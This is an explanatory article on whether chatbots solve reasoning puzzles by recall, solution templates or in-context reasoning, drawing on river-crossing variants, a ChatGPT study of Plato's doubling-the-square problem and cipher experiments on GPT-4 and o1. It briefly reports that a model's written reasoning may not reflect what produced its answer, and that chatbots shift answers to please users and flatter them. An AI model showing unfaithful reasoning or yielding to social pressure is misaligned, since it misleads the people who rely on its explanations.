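# Whether chatbots solve unfamiliar reasoning puzzles by improvising or by recalling learned patterns

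## What a chatbot does when it answers a puzzle

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that replies to written messages in ordinary language. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have given chatbots riddles, logic puzzles and school mathematics, partly for amusement and partly because the answers can be checked. Current chatbots solve most of the classic puzzles, but researchers disagree about how. A chatbot may repeat an answer from the text it learned from, apply a method it has learned for puzzles of that type, or work the answer out from the conditions given. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes mixed evidence. It reports that researchers at Apple found that accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple tasks, but also that a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single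 attempt in May 2026.

### From predicting text to writing out steps

A chatbot runs on a language model. The model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred rounds. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

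The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of books, web pages and computer code, and after each prediction they adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to give the token that really came next a higher probability. They do not write rules for specific puzzles, but the training text can contain both puzzles and their solutions. The puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage goes back at least to a ninth-century manuscript by Alcuin of York, and many retellings on the web include the solution. A model that predicts such pages well will give "cabbage" a high probability after "a wolf, a goat and a". Training can also reward general methods, not just memorized text. Among millions of worked sums, many will be new to the model when it reaches them, and the reliable way to predict the answer to a new sum is to have a method for adding.

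One round of computation passes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model can therefore carry out a fixed sequence of operations in a single round, but struggles with a procedure whose length depends on the puzzle, because it cannot look at an intermediate result, choose the next operation accordingly and stop when the goal is reached. A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps, since each step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. Nwadike and colleagues cite an idealised result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a model allowed to write *t* steps can imitate any *t*-step computation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The result shows what such a model could compute in principle, not that a given chatbot has learned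 to do so.

These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before it answers, often by rewarding chains that end in a correct answer. Such models became common in late 2024. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes them in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) as models that show their working, though the working shown may not be what produced the answer. The extra writing makes a large difference to scores. In *GIM* (2026), Patel, Rezende and McClain tested 22 models on 820 original problems, and the configurations without a reasoning step made up most of the bottom of the ranking. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 0.17 with reasoning set to medium and −0.85 with it switched off, on a scale where the gap between the best and worst scores was about three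 points.

### Three ways to reach an answer

*Recall* means reproducing an answer or a passage from the training text nearly word for word.

In *pattern-based reasoning*, the model treats the puzzle as a variant of a familiar type and applies that type's solution template, a learned method or form of answer with slots for the puzzle's details. Recall is the extreme case, where the model fills in no slots.

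*In-context reasoning* means working out the answer from the conditions stated in the prompt, whether or not the puzzle is of a familiar type. This is the sense in which a chatbot might be said to improvise.

Nwadike and colleagues make similar distinctions using different terms. They define "memorization" as the near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, which works only if the wording changes little. "Comprehension" uses learned associations that still work when the question is paraphrased, but it involves no step-by-step search. In their example, the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to answer a multiple-choice question about where Sammy should go to find people. "Reasoning" is a search through intermediate concepts until a connection between question and answer is found. Memorization and reasoning correspond well to the first and last of the three strategies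 above. Comprehension corresponds only loosely to the middle one, since a solution template can have many steps and so is often richer than an association between words.

There is no sharp border between pattern-based and in-context reasoning. For example, a model could have learned from textbooks to try every permitted move and discard the ones that break a rule. When it applies this method to a new puzzle, it is using something it learned, but the method contains no part of the answer. Much of the disagreement about chatbots is about how to describe that case.

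### The river crossing in three versions

In the classic puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. Without the farmer there, the wolf will eat the goat if they are left together, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. The farmer takes the goat over and returns alone, takes the wolf over and brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over and returns alone, and finally takes the goat over again. (The wolf and the cabbage can swap places.) The step people miss is the fourth, bringing the goat back.

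A model could produce those seven lines from memory, because they are on thousands of web pages. It could also produce them from a template for river puzzles: find the item that can't stay with either of the others, move it first, and bring it back halfway through.

Alternatively, the chatbot could search for a solution. Nwadike and colleagues write a search as a chain of states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, where *x* is the puzzle and each *f* is a move chosen based on the state before it. The search stops at the first state that passes a test *H*. Here a state records which bank the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage are each on. There are sixteen possible arrangements, and in six of them something gets eaten. The only safe first move is to take the goat across. After the third crossing, the farmer is with the wolf and the goat and can't leave them together, so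 the only safe move that doesn't undo the last one is to carry the goat back. The test *H* is that all four are on the far bank, which takes at least seven crossings.

All three routes produce the same seven lines, so a correct answer to the classic puzzle doesn't show which one the model took. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) trace this point to the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who saw a program's correct output as only a first step towards explaining intelligent behaviour, because it doesn't show how the program produced it.

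Telling the strategies apart requires changing the puzzle. A *surface change* alters names, numbers, symbols or story, but not the solution method. Suppose the farmer has a heron, a frog and an open tray of crickets; the heron would eat the frog, and the frog would eat the crickets. The answer is still seven crossings, with the frog now making the extra trips. A *structural change* alters the conditions so that the usual method or answer becomes wrong. Suppose there is only a farmer and a goat, and the boat holds both. The answer is then one crossing.

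| Version | Recall | Pattern-based reasoning | In-context reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, goat, cabbage | Seven crossings, correct | Seven crossings, correct | Seven crossings, correct |
| Heron, frog, crickets | Seven crossings, but with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage | Seven crossings, correct | Seven crossings, correct |
| Farmer and goat, boat holds both | Seven crossings, with a wolf and a cabbage that are not in the puzzle | Several needless crossings | One crossing, correct |

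Even the middle row reveals recall only if the examiner asks for each move. If the examiner asks only for the number of crossings, a chatbot can answer "seven" from memory and be right.

Mind Matters' *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!* (2024), by the economist Gary Smith, reprints four failed chatbot answers to a river-crossing puzzle with only a man, a goat and a boat. ChatGPT had the man take the goat across while leaving the boat behind, then ferry a cabbage that nobody had mentioned. The cabbage looks like recall. GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini kept to the man and the goat but sent them back and forth, which looks more like applying a template for river puzzles when no condition required it. Smith, writing for an outlet sceptical of AI, concluded that language models cannot reason because they do not understand words. Four answers are too few to support that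 conclusion. They are evidence about the strategy behind those particular answers, which came from models that predate reasoning models.

One transcript is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* covered a version with a farmer, two chickens and a boat with room for all of them, and the models wrongly answered five crossings only some of the time.

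Two further failures are more informative because the answers contain more than old text. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) alters a puzzle about four people crossing with their supplies in a boat, raising the boat's limit from 100 kg to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the total load as 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit, but then said the group could not all cross at once and gave an answer of five crossings. It used the prompt's numbers in its arithmetic, but its final answer still followed the pattern of the old puzzle. On the blog Global Nerdy, ChatGPT gave the seven-crossing solution for a wolf, a goat and a burrito, although the blogger had never mentioned wanting to cross a river. Pure recall would have kept the original cabbage, so replacing it with the burrito is a clear case of filling in a template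 with new details. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for stock solutions that appear in answers to puzzles they no longer fit.

A structural change can also make a puzzle harder. One of Patel and colleagues' problems adds weights to the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle: a 70 kg raft, a 60 kg passenger and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift when held. The textbook solution no longer works, and the solver has to satisfy five interacting constraints.

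### What "unfamiliar" can mean

A puzzle can be new to a model in three senses, and the river crossing has an example of each.

An *instance* is new if that exact puzzle was not in the training text. If the farmer in the river-crossing puzzle is named Ingrid and is coming home from a Tuesday market, the wording may well be unique. But the animals and the rules are the same, so a remembered answer will work with hardly any adjustment.

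A puzzle's *surface* is new if the model has not encountered the puzzle's method with those details. Newness is a matter of degree. Using a fox, a chicken and a sack of grain instead would not make the surface new, because that version is also standard, and people also tell the puzzle with a panther, a pig and some porridge. The version with the heron, the frog and the crickets is probably newer. The model can still solve it with a template if it matches the frog to the goat.

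A *structure* is new if no template in the training text fits the conditions as a whole. The raft and the dove come close to this. The farmer with one goat is rare as a puzzle, but plenty of text describes people taking an animal somewhere by boat. A model that gets it wrong has relevant knowledge, but the wording probably triggered the wrong part of it.

The claim that chatbots solve unfamiliar puzzles can be true for new instances of a familiar puzzle and for familiar puzzles with new surface details, even if it is still unsettled for puzzles with new structures. A test provides evidence only about the kind of novelty it contains.

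### Contamination

All of this assumes that one knows what the model has seen in training. Contamination is the presence of a test problem or its answer in a model's training data. It can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory without this being visible in the score. Nwadike and colleagues call this dataset contamination and distinguish it from a milder form, task contamination, in which the model has seen many problems of the same type. They give the example of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. A model that has seen three such problems may still have to work out the fourth. After ten thousand, solving the next one can be closer to routine, even if its exact text is new.

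People outside a laboratory can seldom rule out either kind. The leading developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders can't search it. Even a search could miss a paraphrase, a translation or a forum post that gives the answer without the question. Changing a puzzle's structure also becomes a less reliable test once the new version and its answer are online. The puzzle about the man, the goat and the boat has been online with its correct answer since 2024 at the latest, so a chatbot that answers "one crossing" today may be recalling that answer.

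Outsiders can sometimes detect contamination, though. Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models the first 40% of each of thirty well-known riddles and told them to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles nearly verbatim, which is very hard to do without having stored the text. However, a model that fails to recite a riddle may still have learned its answer.

The stronger safeguard is to write new problems and keep them secret. Patel and colleagues held back all 820 of theirs until they had tested the models, and used services whose terms forbid training on the data. They have since published 615 and kept 205 private. If a later model does noticeably better on the published problems than on the private ones, contamination is the likely reason. Secrecy protects against leaks of specific problems, but those problems may still be of a familiar type, because the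 experts who write them have read the same puzzles as everyone else.

### Where the views part

There are three competing views of how chatbots answer puzzles. The first is that they behave like learners, as ChatGPT seemed to in 2025 when researchers gave it Plato's problem of doubling a square. The second is that they recall learned patterns. The third is that they combine learned steps into solutions nobody had written down. The views differ on whether a familiar-looking puzzle, such as an altered riddle, triggers the remembered answer, whether chatbots can still apply a known method when the symbols, stories and rules are new, and whether their reasoning stays reliable as puzzles get longer. They also differ on whether the steps a chatbot writes out produce its answer, whether its mistakes resemble a human learner's, and how to explain its solutions to problems that had no written answer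 to recall.

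## The view that chatbots behave like learners

In September 2025, the International Journal of Mathematical Education in Science and Technology published "An exploration into the nature of ChatGPT's mathematical knowledge", by Nadav Marco of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Andreas Stylianides of the University of Cambridge. The two mathematics education researchers gave ChatGPT a geometry problem from Plato and expected it to repeat Plato's solution. It gave a different one, and later made a mistake that they thought was very unlikely to have come from its training data. Marco called its behaviour "learner-like", and several news outlets reported the study as a sign that chatbots improvise.

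### Plato's square

The problem comes from the *Meno*, a dialogue of about 385 BCE in which Socrates and a rich young man called Meno discuss whether virtue can be taught. *The geometry in Plato's Meno* (Ratcliffe, Stone and Tschantz, 2021) analyses the dialogue's two geometry problems. The first, which is much easier than the second, is to construct a square with twice the area of a given square. Socrates poses it to an uneducated slave boy in Meno's household and teaches him by asking questions.

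The given square has sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet, so the boy needs the side of a square with an area of 8. He suggests doubling the side, but that gives an area of 16, four times the original, because both the width and the height double. He then tries 3, which gives 9. Socrates eventually leads him to the diagonal, the line that joins two opposite corners of the original square.

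The 4-by-4 square consists of four copies of the original, two above two. Four diagonals, one across each copy, cut off the big square's corners and form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal splits its copy into two halves of area 2, and the tilted square contains one half from each copy, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8, double the original's.

Pythagoras's theorem gives the same result. The diagonal *d* satisfies *d*² = 2² + 2² = 8, so *d* = 2√2, or about 2.83 feet. No fraction equals √2, so the boy could never have found the answer by guessing numbers of feet. Greek geometers could still solve the problem because they accepted a line they could draw as a solution. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a passage in another dialogue, the *Philebus*, as evidence that Plato required constructions made of straight lines and circles, which can be drawn with a ruler and compass.

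Fordham University's *Meno's Paradox* sets out the argument Socrates draws from the lesson. The boy could not state the answer at first, but he could recognise wrong answers and, in the end, the right one. Apparently nothing in his life so far had taught him this, so Socrates proposes that the knowledge was already in him and that learning is a kind of recollection. Empiricist philosophers trace such knowledge to experience instead. According to the University of Washington lecture notes *Plato's Theory of Recollection* (2017), most empiricists, including John Locke and David Hume, accept innate abilities to abstract and to reason but dispute whether concepts or factual knowledge are innate too. Readers have also long complained that Socrates's questions are leading, since he draws the diagonal himself.

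Marco and Stylianides extended the dispute to ChatGPT by asking whether it retrieves mathematical knowledge or generates it. The analogy is loose, because the mathematics a language model can retrieve came from its training text and isn't innate. Retrieval corresponds to recall, but "generation" covers both pattern-based reasoning and in-context reasoning, so evidence that ChatGPT generated an answer doesn't show which it used.

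### The conversation with ChatGPT-4

The researchers began with Socrates's questions, such as whether ChatGPT knew what a square was, and later introduced deliberate errors, objections and new versions of the problem. The full conversation is online. Two shorter accounts are the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to “think on the fly”* and the American Mathematical Society's *Tony’s Take October 2025* (2025), a column by the mathematician Tony Phillips.

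When the researchers asked ChatGPT to double the square, it used algebra. It suggested multiplying the side *s* by √2, which is correct because (√2 × *s*)² = 2*s*². The researchers tried and failed to lead it into the boy's mistake of doubling the side. When they complained that its answer was only an approximation, it kept to algebra. They then said they were disappointed that a chatbot with so much training had no "elegant and exact" answer. ChatGPT responded with the construction on the diagonal, adding, as Phillips reports, that it "should have emphasized" this method earlier. It also showed full knowledge of Plato's work when the researchers asked about it directly.

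They then asked it to double the area of a rectangle without changing its proportions. Their rectangle measured 2 by 3, but the difficulty is easier to see with a 3-by-4 rectangle, whose diagonal is a whole number. Its area is 12, so the new area must be 24. To keep the proportions, both sides must grow by the same factor *k*, which multiplies the area by *k*². So *k* is √2 again, and the new sides are 3√2 (about 4.24) and 4√2 (about 5.66). The original rectangle's diagonal is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which matches neither new side.

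| Attempt with the 3-by-4 rectangle | New sides | New area | Same proportions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own diagonal as the longer side | 3.75 and 5 | 18.75 | Yes |
| Own diagonal as the shorter side | 5 and 6.67 | 33.33 | Yes |
| Square on its own diagonal | 5 and 5 | 25 | No |
| Diagonals of the squares on its two sides | 4.24 and 5.66 | 24 | Yes |

Plato's method works because the diagonal of a square is √2 times its side. The same fact can be used to double the area of the 3-by-4 rectangle. A square drawn on the side of length 3 has a diagonal of 3√2, and a square drawn on the side of length 4 has a diagonal of 4√2. A rectangle with these diagonals as its sides has an area of 3√2 × 4√2 = 24, and its sides keep the ratio 3 to 4.

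ChatGPT didn't find this. It first gave the algebraic answer, scaling both sides by √2. When the researchers asked whether "your beautiful solution with the diagonal" could be adapted, ChatGPT took this to mean the rectangle's diagonal, correctly rejected it, and wrongly concluded that no geometrical solution was available. According to Phillips, the researchers then taught it the construction with the two squares, and ChatGPT praised their "deep understanding and ingenuity".

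In the University of Cambridge's account, the last shape was a triangle. ChatGPT again used algebra, then gave a correct geometrical answer after further prompting. Phillips adds that the triangle was equilateral and that ChatGPT used the technique the researchers had just shown it for the rectangle. Drawing a square on one side of the triangle and using the square's diagonal as the side of a new triangle doubles the area. The university's account doesn't mention the lesson on the rectangle, which makes ChatGPT's success with the triangle look more independent than it was.

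### Whether the square shows improvisation

Stylianides argued from the first part of the conversation that ChatGPT must have been doing more than recalling from memory. If it had only been recalling, he reasoned, it would "almost certainly" have given the classical solution straight away, but it took another approach.

Some coverage made this sound stronger than it is. Live Science's *Scientists asked ChatGPT to solve a math problem* reported that the researchers thought the answer was unlikely to be in the training data, because language models learn mostly from text and the solution is a diagram. If so, a correct answer would have shown ChatGPT solving something unfamiliar. But the University of Cambridge reports that the researchers expected ChatGPT to recognise their questions and reproduce Socrates's solution, because Plato's text is so well known. The Jerusalem Post attributes the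 same expectation to Marco. ChatGPT's knowledge of the dialogue supports this expectation. The square problem and its solution were famous, and the problem was not new to the model in instance, surface or structure.

ChatGPT's answer is still a little surprising, because the researchers used Socrates's own questions, and a program that simply matched its input to the nearest stored text might well have continued with the *Meno*. But multiplying lengths by √2 to double an area is standard school mathematics, and it is why a photocopier enlarges A4 paper to A3, which has twice the area, at a setting of 141%. Training data from the web probably contains this algebraic method far more often than Plato's. If so, a model that relies on learned patterns should answer with algebra first, and the absence of the classical solution shows only that ChatGPT followed a different pattern. Phillips goes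 further and thinks ChatGPT recalled both of its answers for the square, but needed a prompt for the second.

The researchers' objection to the first answer is also open to question. A decimal such as 2.83 is approximate, but 2√2 is exactly the length of the diagonal. ChatGPT's two answers give the same line, once as a number and once as a drawing. So when the researchers asked for something exact and elegant, they were telling ChatGPT what kind of answer they wanted, much as Socrates steered the boy with his questions, rather than exposing a mathematical error.

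Social pressure may also have had an effect. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which can favour agreeable replies, and chatbots often revise an answer after a user objects to it. ChatGPT switched to geometry just after the researchers voiced disappointment, so the switch is weak evidence that it had thought of something new, especially as it had already stored that answer. But pressure can't explain the whole exchange, because ChatGPT didn't accept the boy's mistake and kept using algebra after the first complaint. It changed how it presented the answer but never the arithmetic, which is also what one would expect if it had a reliable method for doubling areas and several ways of presenting the result.

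### Whether the rectangle shows improvisation

ChatGPT's false claim that one cannot double a rectangle geometrically because its diagonal doesn't work is better evidence. Marco put the chance that it came from ChatGPT's knowledge base at "vanishingly small", and inferred that ChatGPT was improvising from the earlier discussion of the square. Few web pages seem likely to make this claim, so recall in the strict sense is a poor explanation.

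Whether changing the square to a rectangle is a surface or a structural change depends on the method. For algebra it is a surface change, since multiplying the sides by √2 doubles the area of any shape, and ChatGPT got that answer right without help. For Plato's construction it is a structural change, because the figure's own diagonal no longer has the right length. When the researchers pressed for a geometric solution, ChatGPT tried the diagonal of the rectangle, found that it failed and gave up. Marco and Stylianides call this overgeneralisation, and Phillips compares it to a child saying "bringed" for "brought", which applies a learned rule outside its range. A solution template fails in the same way, so pattern-based reasoning is a good explanation of the error.

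If ChatGPT had been reasoning from the conversation, it would have combined two facts already stated there: the sides of the rectangle must grow by a factor of √2, and the diagonal of a square is √2 times its side. Together, these were enough to solve the problem. It would be odd to treat its failure to combine them as a strong sign that it was reasoning from the terms of the problem, even if the sentence it produced was new, since language models write new sentences all the time and these can still follow old patterns.

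Even ChatGPT's claim that no solution exists may have followed a learned pattern. Another Greek problem, doubling the cube, asks for a cube with twice the volume of a given one. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that this is impossible with a ruler and compass, and many texts about the problem include that result. ChatGPT could have applied that result to the rectangle. This is a guess that can't be checked from the conversation, but people also confuse the two problems. Ynetnews' *ChatGPT was asked to solve a math riddle from ancient Greece* calls Plato's problem "doubling the cube".

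Phillips suggests that even the mistake could count as recollection, because ChatGPT looked for a geometrical solution in its training data and failed to find one. This reading is harder to accept, because if a correct answer shows successful recall and a wrong one shows failed recall, no answer could count against the recall view. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT made this particular mistake, which the earlier talk of diagonals explains rather well.

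One could test Marco's explanation by giving ChatGPT the rectangle problem in many new conversations, only some of which begin with the square problem, and asking for a geometrical construction in all of them. If the false claim appears mainly after the square problem, ChatGPT is generating it from the conversation. If it appears equally often without the square problem, it comes from training. A further set of conversations could omit the expressions of disappointment to measure the effect of pressure.

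### The "Chat's ZPD"

Marco and Stylianides describe the conversation using a concept from educational psychology, the zone of proximal development (ZPD). The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky defined the ZPD as the distance between what a learner can do alone and what the same learner can do with guidance from an adult or in collaboration with more capable peers. *The Unspoken Crisis of Learning* (2025) pictures it as the middle of three rings, between an inner comfort zone of tasks the learner can already manage alone and an outer frustration zone of tasks that are too hard even with help.

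The two researchers suggest there may be a metaphorical "Chat's ZPD", made up of problems that a chatbot doesn't solve at first but can solve with prompting. This is useful as a description of behaviour because it helps users understand that a chatbot's first answer may not be the best it can give.

However, the three shapes fit the description in different ways. With the square, prompting brought out a solution that ChatGPT already had but had not produced. With the rectangle, prompting did not work, and the researchers had to supply the solution. Only the triangle looks much like learning. After ChatGPT failed to find the construction with squares, the researchers showed it how the construction worked, and it then applied the method to a shape they had not covered. Phillips, who is otherwise inclined to see recall, accepts this as clear evidence that ChatGPT generated knowledge from experience.

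The step from rectangle to triangle was small. An equilateral triangle has only one length to change, so the recipe is shorter than the one for the rectangle. Still, experiments with people suggest that this step shouldn't be dismissed. *From ancient Greece to modern education* (Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues, 2011) took present-day participants through a version of Socrates's dialogue. According to Time, the participants were high school and college students, and the original lesson had 50 questions. After all the questions, including the argument about the diagonal, almost 50% of participants could not double a square of a different size. *Producing or reproducing reasoning?* (Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman, 2017) likewise describes one group of participants who could apply the rule only to the problem in front of them. By that standard ChatGPT did well with the triangle, although it had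 been trained on far more mathematics than a student meeting the problem for the first time would have seen.

The same experiments count against the comparison with learners in another respect. The vast majority of the 2011 participants made the boy's mistake, although they could have given an unlimited number of other wrong answers. ChatGPT did not make this typical human error, even when the researchers encouraged it to. One error is too little evidence that ChatGPT behaves like a learner, though its mistake with the rectangle may resemble a student's. Other researchers have since compared the mistakes of models and students statistically.

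Vygotsky's idea also concerns development over time. A teacher who works in the zone gives support and gradually withdraws it as the learner gains mastery, a practice called scaffolding. ChatGPT showed little sign of needing less support. The researchers had told it that they preferred geometry, but it began with algebra for both the rectangle and the triangle, and they had to ask for the geometry each time. This doesn't show that ChatGPT had failed to learn the geometry, because starting with algebra is not a mistake.

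A more basic difference is that a pupil who has understood a lesson can use it the following week, whereas a conversation does not change a language model's internal numbers. ChatGPT could use the construction for the rectangle because the researchers' explanation was part of the text from which it computed its next reply. In a new conversation without that text, the same model would start from the same point as before. Developers may later train on old conversations, and some chatbots copy notes from one conversation into the next, but neither happens through the exchange itself.

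### One conversation, and the researchers' cautions

These events come from one recorded interaction with ChatGPT-4, which is not a reasoning model and which Ynetnews already described as from OpenAI's previous generation. A chatbot's responses depend partly on chance, so in another run it could have started with Plato's diagonal or found the construction for the rectangle.

Cambridge Mathematics' *ChatGPT end or new beginning for mathematics education* describes a 2023 example in which ChatGPT was asked a version of an old riddle five times. A girl goes for a walk that ends with 1 km north, arrives home and sees a little bear. What colour is the bear? The usual answer is white, because the walk is possible at the North Pole. Each time, ChatGPT replied in slightly different words that the colour was unknown or not given. It was then asked where a walk of one mile south, one mile west and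 one mile north would end where it began, and it answered the North Pole. The repetition makes it unlikely that the first failure was a fluke, and the last answer shows that the model already had the knowledge it needed but the riddle's wording had not prompted it to use it, as with Plato's diagonal.

Marco and Stylianides stress that language models do not think like humans or "work things out", and they warn against over-interpreting their results, since they could not observe what was happening inside ChatGPT. They studied its mathematical knowledge as users perceive it, and at that level they found a blend of retrieval and on-the-fly reasoning. They also see a need to test newer models on a wider range of problems.

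These cautions answer much of the criticism. If "learner-like" describes how the conversation looks to a teacher, it matters little whether the replies came from a template or a fresh derivation, and a single conversation is enough to show that such exchanges can happen. But the cautions don't defend Stylianides's remark about recall or Marco's estimate about the knowledge base, which are both claims about what produced the text. The conversation supports those claims only to the extent that it rules out pure recall, which it does more firmly for the rectangle than for the square.

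For the classroom, the researchers recommend prompts that invite a chatbot to explore a problem together rather than prompts that demand the answer. Stylianides notes that students cannot assume a chatbot's proofs are valid, as they can with proofs in a reputable textbook, so they need to learn to evaluate them. The claim about the rectangle would make a good exercise because a student can refute it by drawing two squares.

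## The view that chatbots recall learned patterns

Marco and Stylianides inferred improvisation from one conversation. Researchers who think chatbots mainly recall patterns use how the models are trained to predict which tasks they will get wrong, then test the prediction on hundreds of examples. Most of them use "recall" to mean something closer to pattern-based reasoning than to copying stored text. They claim that a chatbot does well where its training text contains many similar tasks and answers, and worse elsewhere, even when the unfamiliar task is no harder.

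### The argument from the training objective

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents the argument most fully. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. The paper follows a practice from cognitive science of explaining a system by the problem it developed to solve. For example, the human spine evolved for life on four legs, and some biologists blame back pain on our using it upright. Language models were trained to predict internet text, so when people use them for arithmetic or codes, the results should show traces of text prediction.

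The first sign of recall would be that a model does better on a common task than on a rare one of equal difficulty, because neural networks generally get better at a task the more examples of it they train on.

The second concerns the answer, and the argument for it uses Bayes's rule. Given an input *x*, the model looks for the output *y* with the highest probability P(*y* | *x*), which is proportional to P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*). P(*y*) is how common the output is as a piece of text. If *x* is a coded message, only one *y* fits it, so P(*x* | *y*) is zero for every other candidate and P(*y*) should make no difference. But a trained model only approximates these probabilities. Suppose it gives P(*x* | *y*) a value of 0.9 for the right message and 0.05 for a wrong one, and the wrong message is a hundred times more common as English. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the model picks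 the wrong message. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system good at prediction will tend to behave as if it did this calculation.

They expect the input's frequency to have a similar but weaker effect. This can be tested by holding a task's difficulty fixed and varying how often it, or its answer, appears in text. A program that only follows the rules of the task would score the same throughout. If accuracy rises with frequency, learned patterns are affecting the answers.

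### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. To decode FDW, written with a shift of 3, you count back three places from each letter, so F becomes C, D becomes A and W becomes T, which gives CAT. With a shift of 13, CAT would be written PNG, and with a shift of 12, OMF. Anyone who can decode one of these can decode the others.

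People use some shifts far more often than others. Internet forums conventionally hide spoilers and puzzle hints with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. It is convenient because 13 is half of 26, so the same operation encodes and decodes. Tutorials use a shift of 1 because it is the simplest and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. A shift of 12 has no particular use. McCoy and colleagues counted examples in a large collection of web text and found a shift of 13 over a hundred times more often than a shift of 12.

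They then gave GPT-4 a hundred ordinary news sentences in each of the 25 possible ciphers, telling it the shift and showing it an example each time.

| Shift | Use in web text | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tutorials | 82% |
| 2 | Rare | 2% |
| 3 | Tutorials, as Caesar's cipher | 76% |
| 12 | Rare | Under 3% |
| 13 | Forums | About 50% |

GPT-4's accuracy was also under 3% on all the other shifts. Difficulty can't explain this, since a shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 3. The mistakes also suggest recall. GPT-4 decoded one sentence with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Its answer is good English but has almost nothing to do with the coded letters.

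The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. With the shift kept at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of natural sentences but only 13% of sentences made improbable by swapping in odd words and shuffling the order.

Other tasks followed the same pattern. GPT-4 formed an acronym from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters 3% of the time. Sorting may be the most convincing comparison because it includes a control. Alphabetical order comes up in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting and 32% on the reverse. Ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

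GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which fits this view less well because 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data had a different mix of documents. This is plausible but hard to check, since outsiders have to estimate frequencies from a substitute collection of text.

GPT-4 also had to answer straight away, without writing out any steps. The same team repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. But a gap returned when the team made the tasks harder. If every word in the list began with *i*, o1 sorted better forwards than backwards,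 and if the hidden sentence was improbable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed its length. On cipher and acronym tasks, o1 wrote far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, but scored almost the same on both. Recall alone doesn't easily explain this, because o1 did extra work on the rare version and that work helped it succeed.

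### Ciphers decoded letter by letter

Two members of that team had already studied what happens when a model writes out its steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, none of them a reasoning model, on single seven-letter words. They sorted the words into five groups by probability, from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and encoded them with all 25 shifts. They prompted the model to decode one letter at a time and then write the whole word.

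Each way of solving the problem should leave its own mark on the scores:

- A model that follows the rules exactly should get everything right.
- A model that relies on memory of familiar ciphers should do unusually well at a shift of 13.
- A model drawn to probable text should do better on real words than on nonsense.
- A model that follows the rules but sometimes slips should get worse as the counting gets longer.

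The last prediction depends on how many single-place moves it takes to decode each letter. To undo a shift of *n*, one can count back *n* places or forward 26 − *n*, whichever is shorter. If each move succeeds with probability 0.99, a seven-letter word comes out right about 93% of the time with a shift of 1 or 25. A shift of 12 takes 84 moves for the whole word, which lowers the figure to 43%. A shift of 13 should be the hardest because it takes the most moves, 91.

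GPT-4's scores showed signs of the last three at once. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as expected if GPT-4 was making slips in counting. But it jumped at 13, where it should have been lowest. Accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the word was. In a statistical model that included all the factors, each had a clear effect. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

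Neither pure recall nor perfect rule-following explains the mixed results. GPT-4 averaged 32% with written steps, compared with zero at most shifts without them, so it wasn't carrying out the rules perfectly. But a memory of popular ciphers doesn't explain why a shift of 25 should be easier than a shift of 20. When GPT-4 got letters wrong, it had often counted the right number of places in the wrong direction, which is a mistake made while following a method.

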